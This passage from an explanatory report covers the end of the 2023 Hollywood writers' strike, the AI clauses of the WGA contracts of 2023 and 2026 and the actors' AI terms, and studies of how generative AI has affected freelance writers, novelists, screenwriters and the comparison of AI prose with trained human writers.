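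Talks resumed in person on 20 September, with four studio chief executives attending. Coyle reports that the wording on AI was one reason the talks dragged on that week. The sides reached a tentative deal on 24 September, and the strike ended on 27 September. The main AI protections in the final contract were those the studios had offered in August, so the AI terms changed much less in the last 46 days of the strike than in the first 102. The contract left the courts to decide whether AI training was legal.

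Members ratified the contract on 9 October by 8,435 votes to 90. The guild valued the deal at $233 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WGA members easily ratify new contract to end 148-day strike* (2023). That was slightly closer to the studios' May offer than to the guild's demand. Many writers were already more worried about finding work, because studios were making fewer shows and the contract couldn't force them to make more.

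### Why the writers won terms on AI

Luckily for the writers, the guild's contract expired just as AI writing tools were becoming popular, which John August called a "quirk of the calendar." If it had expired a year earlier, before ChatGPT, the guild would probably have had no AI demand, and its next chance would have come in 2025. Most American workers have no union contract, so their employers can introduce AI without renegotiating one.

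The strike also gave the studios a financial reason to settle. The guild estimated in August that its demands would cost Warner Bros. Discovery $45 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of its revenue. The company told investors in September that the two strikes could reduce its 2023 earnings by up to $500 million. The WGA said in its *Negotiations Update 9-8-23* (2023) that executives at older studios had privately shown that they were willing to compromise on every issue. The AMPTP denied that its members were divided.

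Public sympathy for the writers was high, though its effect is harder to measure. Gallup found in August that 72 percent of Americans sympathised more with the writers and 19 percent more with the studios. An Associated Press-NORC poll in September found 55 percent on the side of writers and actors and 3 percent on the side of the studios, as Fox 13 Seattle reported in *Hollywood actor, writer strikes have broad support among Americans, poll finds*. About half thought it would be good to stop studios from replacing writers with AI, according to AP-NORC's *Half of the public approve writers and actors striking against Hollywood studios* (2023). But many supporters wouldn't consider cancelling a streaming service or boycotting films, so their sympathy cost the studios little directly. It probably helped more by encouraging the strikers and other unions. Keyser told members at the start not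 to worry about public opinion, but he later considered broad support critical to their success.

Copyright law also gave writers an advantage that most other workers, such as an insurance company's customer service staff, lack. The US Copyright Office registers only work with a human author, so a studio that replaced its writers completely might not own the copyright to the result. Brookings argues that this gave both sides an interest in keeping people involved.

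Some observers thought the studios had given up very little. The media executive Barry Diller said after the deal that the writers had won "a paragraph that protected nothing from no one". In May, Understanding AI's *Hollywood writers strike to keep AI out of their industry* had argued that AI could soon write a mediocre script, but that Hollywood already had thousands of those from amateurs. It concluded that a ban would make little difference for several years and that the studios might concede it fairly easily. Even some strikers thought little of the tools. Danny Strong, the creator of *Dopesick*, told Coyle that ChatGPT was "a terrible writer".

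Diller's criticism is too harsh, because the contract protects a writer from losing about three-quarters of a fee. It is fairer when applied to AI training, which the guild failed to restrict. The studios held out for more than three months, then accepted most of the rules on pay and credit in a single offer, so the prediction that they would concede easily was only partly right. Their initial resistance makes sense even if the tools were useless in 2023, because contract terms tend to last. Keyser said the AMPTP treats an existing provision as settled and resists reopening it, so a rule that cost nothing in 2023 could become expensive once AI could write a usable draft.

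The weakness of the AI tools also helped the writers. Raphael Bob-Waksberg, the creator of *BoJack Horseman*, told Brookings that studios forced to choose between writers and machines would still choose the writers, because the machines weren't good enough. He wanted the rules in the contract before the machines improved.

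## What the 2023 and 2026 writers' contracts protect

The AI rules that the writers and studios agreed on in September 2023 became Article 72 of the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), seven short paragraphs lettered A to G. In 2026 they carried the article into the next contract and added a rule about AI training. Article 72 mostly protects a writer's pay, credit and rights when studios use generative AI (GAI), which it doesn't ban.

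### Article 72, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph A defines GAI as AI that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce content, and gives examples including ChatGPT and Midjourney. The definition excludes "traditional AI", such as the software behind computer-generated effects. The full text is in the WGA's memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2023).

Under paragraph B, neither kind of AI is a writer, because neither is a person. Nothing AI writes therefore counts as literary material. Without this rule, a studio could argue that a machine-written script was literary material, and that the next person to work on it was only revising it. The rule also applies to "any prior MBA", so a studio can't avoid it by relying on an older contract.

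Paragraph C contains the main protections. It applies when a company gives a writer AI-written material that nobody has published or otherwise exploited, and tells the writer to base a script on it. It has four rules, each of which prevents a different loss:

- **Disclosure:** The company must tell the writer that AI produced the material, so the writer knows not to accept a rewrite fee.
- **Pay:** The material doesn't count as assigned material, meaning material that a company gives a writer to work from. Writers who start from assigned material have a lower minimum fee.
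- **Credit:** The material isn't source material, so it can't reduce the writer's credit or the residuals that depend on it.
- **Separated rights:** The material can't disqualify the writer from these rights, which include payments for sequels.

These rules also apply when a writer chooses to use AI with the company's consent. The script counts as the writer's literary material, so the studio can't later claim that scenes written with ChatGPT have no author to pay.

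Paragraph D requires writers to get the company's consent before using AI and to follow its AI policies. The company can refuse any use, including one that might weaken its copyright. The paragraph mainly protects the company, because American copyright law requires a human author.

Paragraph E bars companies from requiring writers, as a condition of employment, to use ChatGPT or a similar program to write a script. Companies may require programs that don't generate text, such as a plagiarism detector. An AI-text detector seems to fit that description, so companies can probably screen writers' scripts for AI. Article 72 sets out no procedure for a writer whose script a detector wrongly flags.

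Paragraph F only reserves each side's rights on AI training. A writer who has kept certain rights in a script, or the guild on that writer's behalf, can still argue that training AI on it is unlawful. If the contract had regulated AI in detail without mentioning training, a studio might have claimed that the guild had accepted it. The law firm Perkins Coie also reads the paragraph as a reservation of rights that leaves the issue unresolved. Some early coverage made it sound much stronger. *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers’ new WGA contract* (Carpenter, 2023) quotes a labour scholar who thought the contract prevented studios from using writers to train AI.

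Paragraph G requires each company to meet with the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss its current and planned uses of GAI. This is close to the annual meeting the studios offered in May 2023. The meetings can give the guild early warning of a studio's plans, but they are subject to confidentiality agreements, so members may never hear what the guild learns.

### Rewriting an AI draft

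The first example in Article 72 is the cheap rewrite that writers had feared. A studio generates a complete screenplay and tells Writer A to rewrite it. The studio must pay at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus a supplement because there is no assigned material. AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) lists these as $103,822 and $23,077 for a film costing $5 million or more, a total of $126,899. The WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) gives the same minimum for an original screenplay without a treatment (a prose outline of the film). Without paragraph C, the studio could pay the rewrite minimum of $46,152.

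The table compares Writer A's position in the two cases, at the rates in force until 1 May 2027.

| | With paragraph C | If the AI draft counted as an existing script |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay, film costing $5 million or more | $126,899 | $46,152 |
| Minimum pay, cheaper film | $61,990 | $30,273 |
| Credit | The AI draft doesn't count against Writer A | The studio could argue that Writer A only revised an existing story |
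| Separated rights | The AI draft can't disqualify Writer A | Writer A could lose them |
| Notice | The studio must say that AI wrote the draft | The studio could keep quiet |

On the more expensive film, the clause is worth $80,747 to Writer A, or 64 percent of the fee. That's less than the three-quarters implied by the Brookings figures in the previous section, which compared a rewrite with an original screenplay including a treatment. The minimum for a screenplay with a treatment is now $173,215, but Article 72 doesn't guarantee that amount to a writer who receives an AI draft, so a studio that would otherwise have ordered a treatment can still save $46,316 by starting with AI.

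A lower fee would also reduce the writer's benefits. Companies pay an additional 27.75 percent of a film writer's earnings into the guild's pension, health and parental leave plans, so those plans would receive about $22,400 less for the cheaper rewrite. The writer could also lose health insurance. When the 2026 contract was signed, a writer had to earn $46,759 in a year to qualify, according to the WGA's summary of the deal. A single rewrite at the new minimum would have paid $607 less than that.

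A writing credit can be worth more than the writer's fee. Credited film writers share 1.2 percent of what the distributor earns from showing the film on television and streaming services, which would be $120,000 on earnings of $10 million.

Paragraph C gives the full fee only to the first person who works on the AI draft. If the studio then hires Writer B to rewrite Writer A's version, Writer B can be paid the ordinary rewrite minimum. This is reasonable, since Writer B is rewriting a person's script, but it means a studio can still use AI to hire fewer people. Suppose a film would normally need a first draft by Writer A and a rewrite by Writer B, at a minimum cost of $173,051. If AI produces the first draft and Writer A does the only rewrite, the studio pays $126,899 and does not hire Writer B.

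In the second example in Article 72, a company gives a television writer an AI-generated story and asks for a script based on it. For a one-hour network episode, the company must pay the writer at least $47,460, the minimum for a story and script together. Without the clause, it could pay only the script minimum, $31,225.

Source material used to reduce television residuals too. A writer who adapted it usually got a "Teleplay by" credit, which paid about two-thirds of the full fixed residual. For a one-hour episode on Netflix or a similar service, that meant $23,216 in the first year instead of $33,514, according to the WGA's guide to the 2026 contract. The new contract pays these writers the full residual if nobody else has a story credit. The change wasn't presented as an AI rule, but it reduces what a television writer would lose if AI output counted as source material.

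### What studios may still do

The WGA's 2023 contract doesn't contain the ban on AI writing that the guild originally demanded, although the guild told members in its summary that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material". Paragraph B only means that a script written by AI isn't literary material. A studio could film an AI-generated script without hiring a writer and still comply with Article 72. The main obstacles would be the quality of the script and the studio's doubtful claim to its copyright.

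The article also doesn't protect the number of writing jobs. In Billy Ray's scenario of a three-person writers' room, Ray would now earn a full fee for rewriting each AI draft, but the other two writers could still lose their jobs. The staffing rules that the guild won in the same strike would help them more. Carpenter reports that a season of 13 or more episodes now needs at least six writers, and the studio must employ them for 20 weeks or for as long as the writers' room is open, whichever is shorter. These rules don't mention AI, but they limit how far a studio can use it to shrink a writers' room.

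Another gap is that paragraph C covers only AI material that nobody has published or exploited. If a studio bought the film rights to a self-published novel that AI wrote, it could argue that the novel is ordinary source material. That classification would reduce the screenwriter's minimum from $126,899 to $103,822 and put the separated rights at risk. Companies have promised not to publish AI material in order to evade the clause. But that promise doesn't clearly cover a novel that a stranger published for other reasons, and AI novels are now common on Amazon.

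The contract doesn't prohibit training on scripts either, so the guild has fought that mostly outside the contract. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, asking them to stop AI developers from taking writers' work. It has also endorsed bills that would make developers disclose their training data. In November 2025 it joined a brief supporting Thomson Reuters in its case against Ross Intelligence, which Thomson Reuters won on appeal in 2026. In October 2026 it joined two more briefs in the *New York Times*' case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

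These rules apply only to work covered by the MBA. The guild negotiates separate terms for animation and has special agreements for video games and podcasts. Article 72 does not cover screenwriters on non-union productions, self-published novelists, newspaper reporters or illustrators.

### Disclosure without a detector

A studio could save $80,747 on a single script by hiding that a draft came from AI, and Article 72 sets no specific penalty for doing so. The contract also gives the guild no tool for checking a studio's drafts.

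A suspicious writer could run the draft through a detector. If the detector flagged it, the writer would have good reason to ask the studio where it came from. An unflagged draft could still be AI-generated, since Pangram missed most of one model's rewrites of scientific abstracts. Pangram might do better or worse on a screenplay, which is mostly short lines of dialogue and stage directions.

It's also unclear whether studios have to disclose AI-generated notes on a script. The WGA's guide for members, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, says they do. But paragraph C covers written material that the company tells a writer to use as the basis for a script, and a studio could argue that comments on an existing draft don't qualify. This matters because an executive is probably more likely to ask a chatbot for notes than for a complete screenplay.

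The rules for deciding screen credits provide an indirect check. A company must send its proposed credits to the guild and to every participating writer. If anyone disputes them, the company must also hand over the available scripts and source material. A studio that had passed off an AI draft as human work would then have to name the draft's author or explain where the draft came from. But this happens only when a film or show gets made, and by then the writer may have been working for the lower fee for months.

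Writers and the guild can challenge violations through the contract's usual grievance and arbitration procedures. There is no public record of a case under Article 72. The WGA's page on AI, updated on 13 November 2026, lists court briefs, letters, bills and consultation responses, but no grievances or arbitrations. On the same page, the guild promises to enforce the rules strongly and asks members to report any AI material they receive.

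The absence of cases could mean that studios are following the rules, that the parties have settled disputes privately, or that writers haven't noticed violations. In 2025 the guild reported that it had found no major studio generating written material with AI, which supports the first explanation, but the guild can act only on what its members and the companies tell it. Some members may not have known what to look for. In December 2025, more than two years after the rules took effect, the guild held an online event to teach members about the rules, including what companies must disclose to writers.

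Some researchers have tried to record AI use instead of detecting it. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2024), by Hoque, Mashiat and colleagues, cites the writers' strike and presents HaLLMark, a writing tool with a built-in language model. The tool stores the writer's exchanges with the model and shows how those exchanges contributed to the text. In a test with 13 creative writers, the researchers found that it helped the writers keep a sense of control and ownership. The writers could also use the record to show a publisher how they had used AI.

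A screenwriter could use such a provenance record to show that a script stayed within the studio's AI policy, or to answer a false accusation. But HaLLMark records only what happens inside it, so it can't rule out that the writer also used another chatbot. It also wouldn't help a writer who received a suspicious draft from a studio, unless the studio kept a similar record and agreed to share it.

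### What the 2026 contract adds

The next contract took effect on 2 May 2026 and runs until 1 May 2030, a year longer than usual. The WGA (2026) announced on 24 April that members had ratified it by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38 percent. In 2023, nearly twice as many members had voted, and only 1 percent had voted no. The guild did not strike this time. Its priority was its health fund, which rising medical costs and a shortage of work had strained. The studios agreed to contribute a projected $280 million in new money over four years.

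The new contract keeps all the 2023 AI rules and adds one to paragraph G. A company must notify the guild in writing when it licenses scripts for AI training, but only if the deal meets several conditions set out in the memorandum of agreement published by the WGA (2026):

- The licence goes to an outside company that isn't affiliated with the studio.
- The studio receives compensation for it.
- The licence covers literary material written under the guild's contract.
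- The AI system is commercially available and open to the public.
- The purpose of the training is to create new output.

A studio therefore doesn't have to notify the guild if it trains its own model on scripts, lets a sister company do so, or pays an outside firm to build a private tool for its staff. The rule also sets no deadline, so the studio could give notice after signing the deal.

Once notified, the guild can ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The words "if any" mean that writers have no right to be paid for the licence. Suppose a studio licenses 1,000 scripts for $20 million. The guild could ask for half the money, or $10,000 a script. The studio could refuse to pay anything and still meet its obligations, as long as it sent the notice and attended the meeting.

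The guild's descriptions are slightly more generous than the contract. Its AI page says companies must give notice "including any remuneration for writers", but the contract makes payment only a topic for the meeting. The guild also says the rule covers licences for films and shows made from writers' scripts. A studio might dispute that, because the contract mentions only literary material.

Even so, the notice has some value, because the guild can't object to a deal it doesn't know about. Once notified, it can ask for payment, warn the writers concerned or consider legal action.

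The 2026 contract also created a minimum fee for a "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. For a film costing $5 million or more, the fee is $57,500, compared with $46,152 for an ordinary rewrite. It applies only if the writer's own contract uses the term, so a studio can avoid it by leaving the phrase out. A writer who replaces an AI script instead of a person's earns at least $126,899, more than twice the page-one minimum.

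### The actors' terms

Actors face a different threat because AI can copy a particular person. In 2023, their union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of an actor's voice or appearance. According to SAG-AFTRA's summary of the deal, producers must get an actor's informed consent to make and use a replica, and must pay for it. The rule covers living and dead members, whether the producer scans an actor on set or builds the copy from existing material.

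The 2023 contract gave actors less protection against synthetic performers, which are AI characters that aren't copies of any one person. Producers needed an actor's consent only if they had used the actor's name and features in a prompt and the result had a recognisable eye, ear, nose or mouth. They could use a character that resembled nobody without anyone's consent, even though it could take an actor's job.

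The actors' 2026 contract deals with that problem. Producers state that they don't intend to use synthetic performers in human roles unless this would bring "significant additional value" to the production, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. The contract also adds limits on digital replicas.

A statement of intent is weaker than a ban, but disputes can go to arbitration. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that the union expects this to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. That will depend on what arbitrators accept as "significant additional value". If they accepted a lower budget, the test would exclude very little. Members approved the contract with 91.4 percent of the vote, though only 19.3 percent of eligible members voted.

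The writers' contract has no comparable test, so a studio doesn't need to show that an AI script is better than a human one before using it. But the writers' rules are more precise. An arbitrator who finds that a studio gave a writer an AI draft can look up the minimum fee in a table, while one in an actors' case may have to decide how much an artificial character improved a film.

### Were the AI gains worth much?

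The guild describes its 2023 protections as "groundbreaking" and says it expanded them in 2026, but its ratification announcement does not list the new AI rule among the gains. The gains it lists include health funding, higher minimums, better residuals and the page-one rewrite fee. The announcement mentions AI only in a quotation from Tom Fontana, president of the guild's eastern branch, who says the unions will monitor AI trends.

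The harshest criticism came from the left. The World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) calls the writers' and actors' contracts a "coordinated betrayal" by union officials. The site wants workers to organise in committees independent of those officials, so it was unlikely to praise any deal they negotiated. But it has a point about the writers' AI terms. AI improved greatly in the three years between the contracts, yet the guild won notice of some training deals and a meeting about them.

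LRI Online's *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from a labour-relations consultancy, had already argued that Article 72 of the 2023 contract protects the studios as much as the writers. That's true of paragraph D, which gives studios a veto over writers' use of AI, but paragraph C gives writers valuable protections and the studios nothing comparable. Grindley observes in *A Pyrrhic Victory* that the rules aim to limit AI but implicitly assume that studios will use it. The pay rule depends on that assumption, because it sets a fee for a writer who receives an AI draft and has no effect if the studio never hires a writer.

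The guild's strongest defence is that it kept the 2023 rules when writers had little bargaining power. Work was scarce, and the health fund urgently needed money. The guild says it accepted a four-year contract in exchange for that money. The extra year may hurt writers on AI. Unless the studios agree to reopen the contract early, writers can't add a limit on training or on AI-written scripts before May 2030, more than seven years after ChatGPT's release.

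## What happened to writers' and illustrators' paid work

The clearest evidence that AI has taken paid work from writers and illustrators comes from online freelance platforms. Clients hire freelancers for short jobs, such as a product description or a logo, and can stop hiring from one week to the next. No union contract protects the freelancers. ChatGPT's release was sudden, so economists could compare the months before and after it.

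### Freelance jobs before and after ChatGPT

Freelance work might have declined in late 2022 even without AI. To allow for that, economists compare work that AI can do with work that it mostly can't, a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

$E$ is the amount of exposed work, such as copywriting, and $U$ is the amount of unexposed work, such as video editing. The method assumes that without AI, both would have followed the same trend. If, for example, writing jobs fell from 100 to 75 while video jobs fell from 100 to 95, the estimated effect of AI would be a loss of 20 writing jobs, because the other 5 would probably have disappeared anyway.

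Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing platforms, from January 2022 to April 2023 in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, relative to those in less exposed work. Freelancers in design and art had nearly the same losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. This similarity makes the writing result more convincing, because the image generators came out months before ChatGPT and affected different people, so a single downturn is unlikely to explain both.

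The average freelancer in the data earned about $200 a month on Upwork, so a loss of 5.2 percent is roughly $10. The true loss may be larger, because Hui and colleagues saw only accounts still active in April 2023, which leaves out anyone who had already quit. They also couldn't see work outside the platform.

A good record didn't protect freelancers, and the best ones may have lost the most. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the same researchers, suggests that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work almost as good as the best, so clients have less reason to pay for a strong reputation. INFORMS's press release, *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, says that each 1 percent increase in past earnings came with an additional 1.7 percent loss of monthly income. That can't be true across the whole range, because a freelancer with twice another's past earnings would lose an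 extra 170 percent of their income. The researchers' paper calls its evidence on top freelancers suggestive.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted job posts on another large platform, which they don't name. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21 percent more than posts for data entry, audio and video work. Posts for image work fell 17 percent after the image generators arrived. A working-paper version, *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2024), based on 1.2 million posts, gives separate declines of 30 percent for writing, 18 percent for graphic design and 16 percent for 3D modelling. Posts fell most for the kinds of work that people were searching for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which supports the idea that AI was the cause.

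Freelancers leaving the market can explain why writing posts fell 30 percent while jobs per freelancer fell only 2 percent. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which the number of active writers and translators also shrank after ChatGPT, though more slowly than the number of jobs. Suppose 100 freelancers share 100 jobs, and then 30 jobs and 27 freelancers disappear. The 73 who remain share 70 jobs, so each has on average only about 4 percent less work, although more than a quarter of the freelancers have left.

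*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed figures, including the best ones on translators. It sorts more than 3 million job postings from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 kinds of work, and classifies each kind by whether AI could replace it, assist it, or do neither. The table shows how demand for some of these kinds of work changed after ChatGPT's release.

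| Kind of work | Change in demand |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages for websites | −59% |
| Writing about property for sale | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Machine-learning programming | +24% |
| Building AI chatbots | +179% |

Postings for replaceable work fell 7 percent outright, but 25 percent compared with work that AI didn't affect. Most of that gap comes from growth elsewhere on the platform that writers and translators missed. The losses were concentrated in jobs lasting up to three weeks. New work such as building chatbots does little to help most of the people who lost work, since few translators can switch to it.

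Not every job post leads to paid work. Clients on the platform Demirci and colleagues studied filled as few as a quarter of their job posts. But *AI and Jobs* (2023) found that completed jobs in business writing also fell.

All these figures describe roughly the first ten months after ChatGPT's release, when models wrote much worse than they do now. Newer research has mostly looked at the whole economy, where effects are harder to find, partly because the jobs most exposed to AI also tend to be sensitive to general economic conditions. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several studies that found little overall effect on employment. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI adoption wasn't the main reason for a fall in early-career employment. These results are consistent with the freelance studies, because freelance writing is a tiny part of any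 economy, and an employer who automates one of an employee's tasks still needs someone for the others.

### What writers report about their income

Novelists don't usually sell their books through freelance platforms, so most evidence about their income comes from surveys. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) surveyed published novelists in the UK. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39 percent of the 258 respondents said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85 percent expected it to in future. Just over half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely.

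Some of the lost income came from other jobs that novelists do to support their writing. These jobs may include the kind of commercial work that disappeared from the freelance platforms. Even a random sample of 258 people would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points around the 39 percent figure, and novelists who had lost money had more reason to answer the survey. Novelists who get fewer commissions also can't always tell whether clients switched to AI, found someone cheaper or cut their budgets.

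Writers tend to be more pessimistic about their profession than about their own careers. For *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), Lamb, Brown and Grossman surveyed 137 people who had ever earned money from prose fiction, recruiting them through writers' online groups and Lamb's social media. The sample included far more queer and disabled writers than the profession does, so they reported results separately for writers who were both queer and disabled and for everyone else. Among the 75 writers who weren't both, 38 percent said making money had become harder for them over the past five years, and 26 percent said it had become easier. When asked about writers in general, 57 percent said harder and 7 percent said easier. Writers who were both queer and disabled were also more pessimistic about writers in general than about themselves. Median income from fiction across the whole sample was $1,500,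 so many respondents had little fiction income to lose.

Freelance writers often use AI themselves. For *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova surveyed 301 writers on Toloka, a platform where much of the work is writing text to train AI models. Chatbots were used by 73 percent, and fear of losing work was widespread among both users and non-users. About 40 percent of the writers invited took part, and one of the three researchers works for Toloka. People who write training data for a living are presumably more comfortable with AI than most writers, so their fear of losing work is more striking, and the 73 percent is less representative of writers in general.

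Three-quarters of the visual artists in the survey described earlier also felt less secure in their work, but the survey mainly reached people who disliked AI. The job postings are better evidence of lost work for both illustrators and translators, because they record what clients did.

### Television and film jobs

Television writing jobs fell sharply around the time of the 2023 strike, but AI probably had little to do with it. The WGA published figures on the series its members write. The last row of the table is the number of jobs divided by the number of series.

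| Season | 2018–19 | 2019–20 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 345 | 345 | 362 | 228 |
| Writing jobs | 3,011 | 2,722 | 3,138 | 1,819 |
| Jobs per series | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 8.0 |

Between the last two seasons, the number of writing jobs fell by 1,319, or 42 percent. If the number of writers per series had stayed the same, the 228 remaining series would have provided about 1,976 jobs. The drop in the number of series therefore accounts for about 88 percent of the loss. The rest came from smaller writing staffs, but staffs were just as small in 2019–20, three years before ChatGPT. Junior writers' share of the jobs fell only slightly, from 26 to 25 percent. A larger drop might be expected if studios were using AI for first drafts.

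The guild blamed the decline of cable television, cuts by streaming services, and the studios' slowness to settle the strike, which shortened the season. It didn't mention AI, although it would have had good reason to if its members were losing jobs to AI. Meredith Stiehm, then president of the guild's western branch, said in a Michigan Public report (2024) that orders for new shows kept falling after the strike.

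Jobs disappeared across the whole American film and video industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* reports that production employed 289,000 people in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, and about 100,000 fewer in early 2026. Many of them were camera operators, carpenters and drivers, whom a language model can't replace. Writers don't seem to have done worse than the rest. WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, a summary of a Deadline story, says that 27 percent fewer members of the Writers Guild's western branch reported earnings in 2025 than three years earlier, while production employment fell by about 35 percent. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things.

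The film figures are more consistent with an effect from AI. Studios released 198 guild-covered films in 2022 and 197 in 2024, so a fall in releases can't explain why the number of screenwriters with work in the first nine months of the year fell by 15 percent between those years. A cut in development could explain it, because studios pay for scripts long before a film comes out and never make many of them. Total earnings fell by only 6 percent, so the average for a working screenwriter rose from about $183,000 to about $202,000 before inflation. If studios had been widely replacing first drafts with cheap rewrites, that average would probably have fallen. Screenwriters' pay was also falling well before ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *Despite streaming boom, median writer pay has fallen in last decade* (2023) reported that it had dropped 14 percent in five years after inflation.

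### AI prose against trained writers

Clients may accept an AI-written "About us" page that is only adequate, but publishers and studios need better writing, and researchers have tested whether AI can provide it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) recruited 28 writers for its main experiment, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They were paid $75 a passage and had no time limit. For each passage, they got 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions.

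The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books and cut them into pieces of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised each piece, and the fine-tuned copy learned to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. The training data excluded the passages that the human writers were recreating.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers from the US and UK judged the passages, though the writers never judged their own work. They read one human and one AI passage in random order, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they saw the original author's passage as well and chose the closer imitation. The researchers collected 10,920 judgements.

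| Judges and question | Chose AI working from instructions alone | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

Trained writers clearly preferred human prose until the model was fine-tuned on the author's books, after which they preferred the AI's prose. General readers slightly preferred the AI's prose even before fine-tuning.

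These percentages look less dramatic than the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise. If judges choose the AI passage with probability $p$, the odds ratio compares the odds of choosing AI with the odds of choosing the human:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The trained writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for style therefore means that they chose the fine-tuned AI 74 percent of the time, or about three times as often as the human, not eight. The first column of the table applies this formula to the published odds ratios, and the second column gives percentages taken directly from the paper.

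General readers agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance, while trained writers agreed fairly well. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) found that, in their written explanations, general readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and character. One general reader complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences.

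That paper reports more lopsided results, with trained writers preferring human prose in 82.7 percent of comparisons before fine-tuning. It appears to reuse the same passages and judgements, so it isn't a second test. It counts the majority verdict of three judges on each pair, which makes a moderate preference look stronger.

Fine-tuning also made the AI's writing harder to detect. Pangram identified 97 percent of the passages that the models wrote from instructions alone, but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned passages. GPTZero identified none of the fine-tuned passages, which contained fewer of the clichés that had made the others detectable.

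Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the $25,000 would buy a finished novel, whereas someone would still have to plan, select and edit the model's raw text. If a publisher paid a person $10,000 to do that, it would save about 60 percent instead of 99.7 percent. Fine-tuning is a one-time expense, so another 100,000 words in the same style would cost about $3.

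### How the writers reacted

A few weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. Before the interviews, each writer received 15 pairs of passages. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred the AI's passage to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred the AI's passage to a colleague's. The AI had won all 15 comparisons, which probably made the writers' reactions stronger than a typical sample of pairs would have.

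Many writers were shaken. One, who had expected to recognise AI writing, was "pretty horrified", and another asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" Some questioned their own taste, including one who worried about having chosen what was easy to read over what was original. Others defended writing as a way of thinking that is valuable to the writer even if a machine can produce a similar page.

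Almost all the writers worried about AI's ability to imitate literary voices, and several expected new novelists to suffer most. One was more hopeful, believing that readers want a person's name on a novel. The experiment didn't test that, because the judges didn't know which passages came from AI. Readers who knew might choose differently, or they might still buy the AI book because it was cheaper.

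### From 450 words to a novel or script

The people and AI models recreating each passage worked from a summary of what happens in it, so they didn't have to invent a plot or characters, or decide the purpose of a scene. An 80,000-word novel is about 180 times as long as the longest passage in the experiment, and its writer has to keep the facts consistent, develop the characters and make the ending follow from the beginning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that their passages may not reflect these demands.

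A screenplay is even further from the writing tested in this experiment. It consists mostly of dialogue and action for other people to perform, and a screenwriter has to revise it repeatedly as producers, directors and actors ask for changes. The results give no evidence of whether an AI that can imitate a page of Marilynne Robinson would be good at this work.

The human competition was also weaker than the title suggests. The AI beat talented young writers who were paid $75 to imitate famous authors. The researchers left out the famous authors' own writing because judges might have recognised it or found it online. The fine-tuning results are based on just 30 AI passages, one for each author, though the AI did better than the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30.

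Still, a whole book written by AI doesn't have to match Han Kang's writing to compete for readers' money. Some AI-written genre novels already sell well on Amazon. The models in the experiment are also more than two years old. In a later *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI's.

### Replacement, higher output or editing

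Economists and writers interpret the changes in paid work in three ways:

- **Replacement:** clients use AI for work they would otherwise have paid a person to do.
- **Higher output:** writers and artists use AI to work faster, and lower prices bring in more clients.
- **Editing:** clients still hire people, but to fix AI drafts instead of writing their own.

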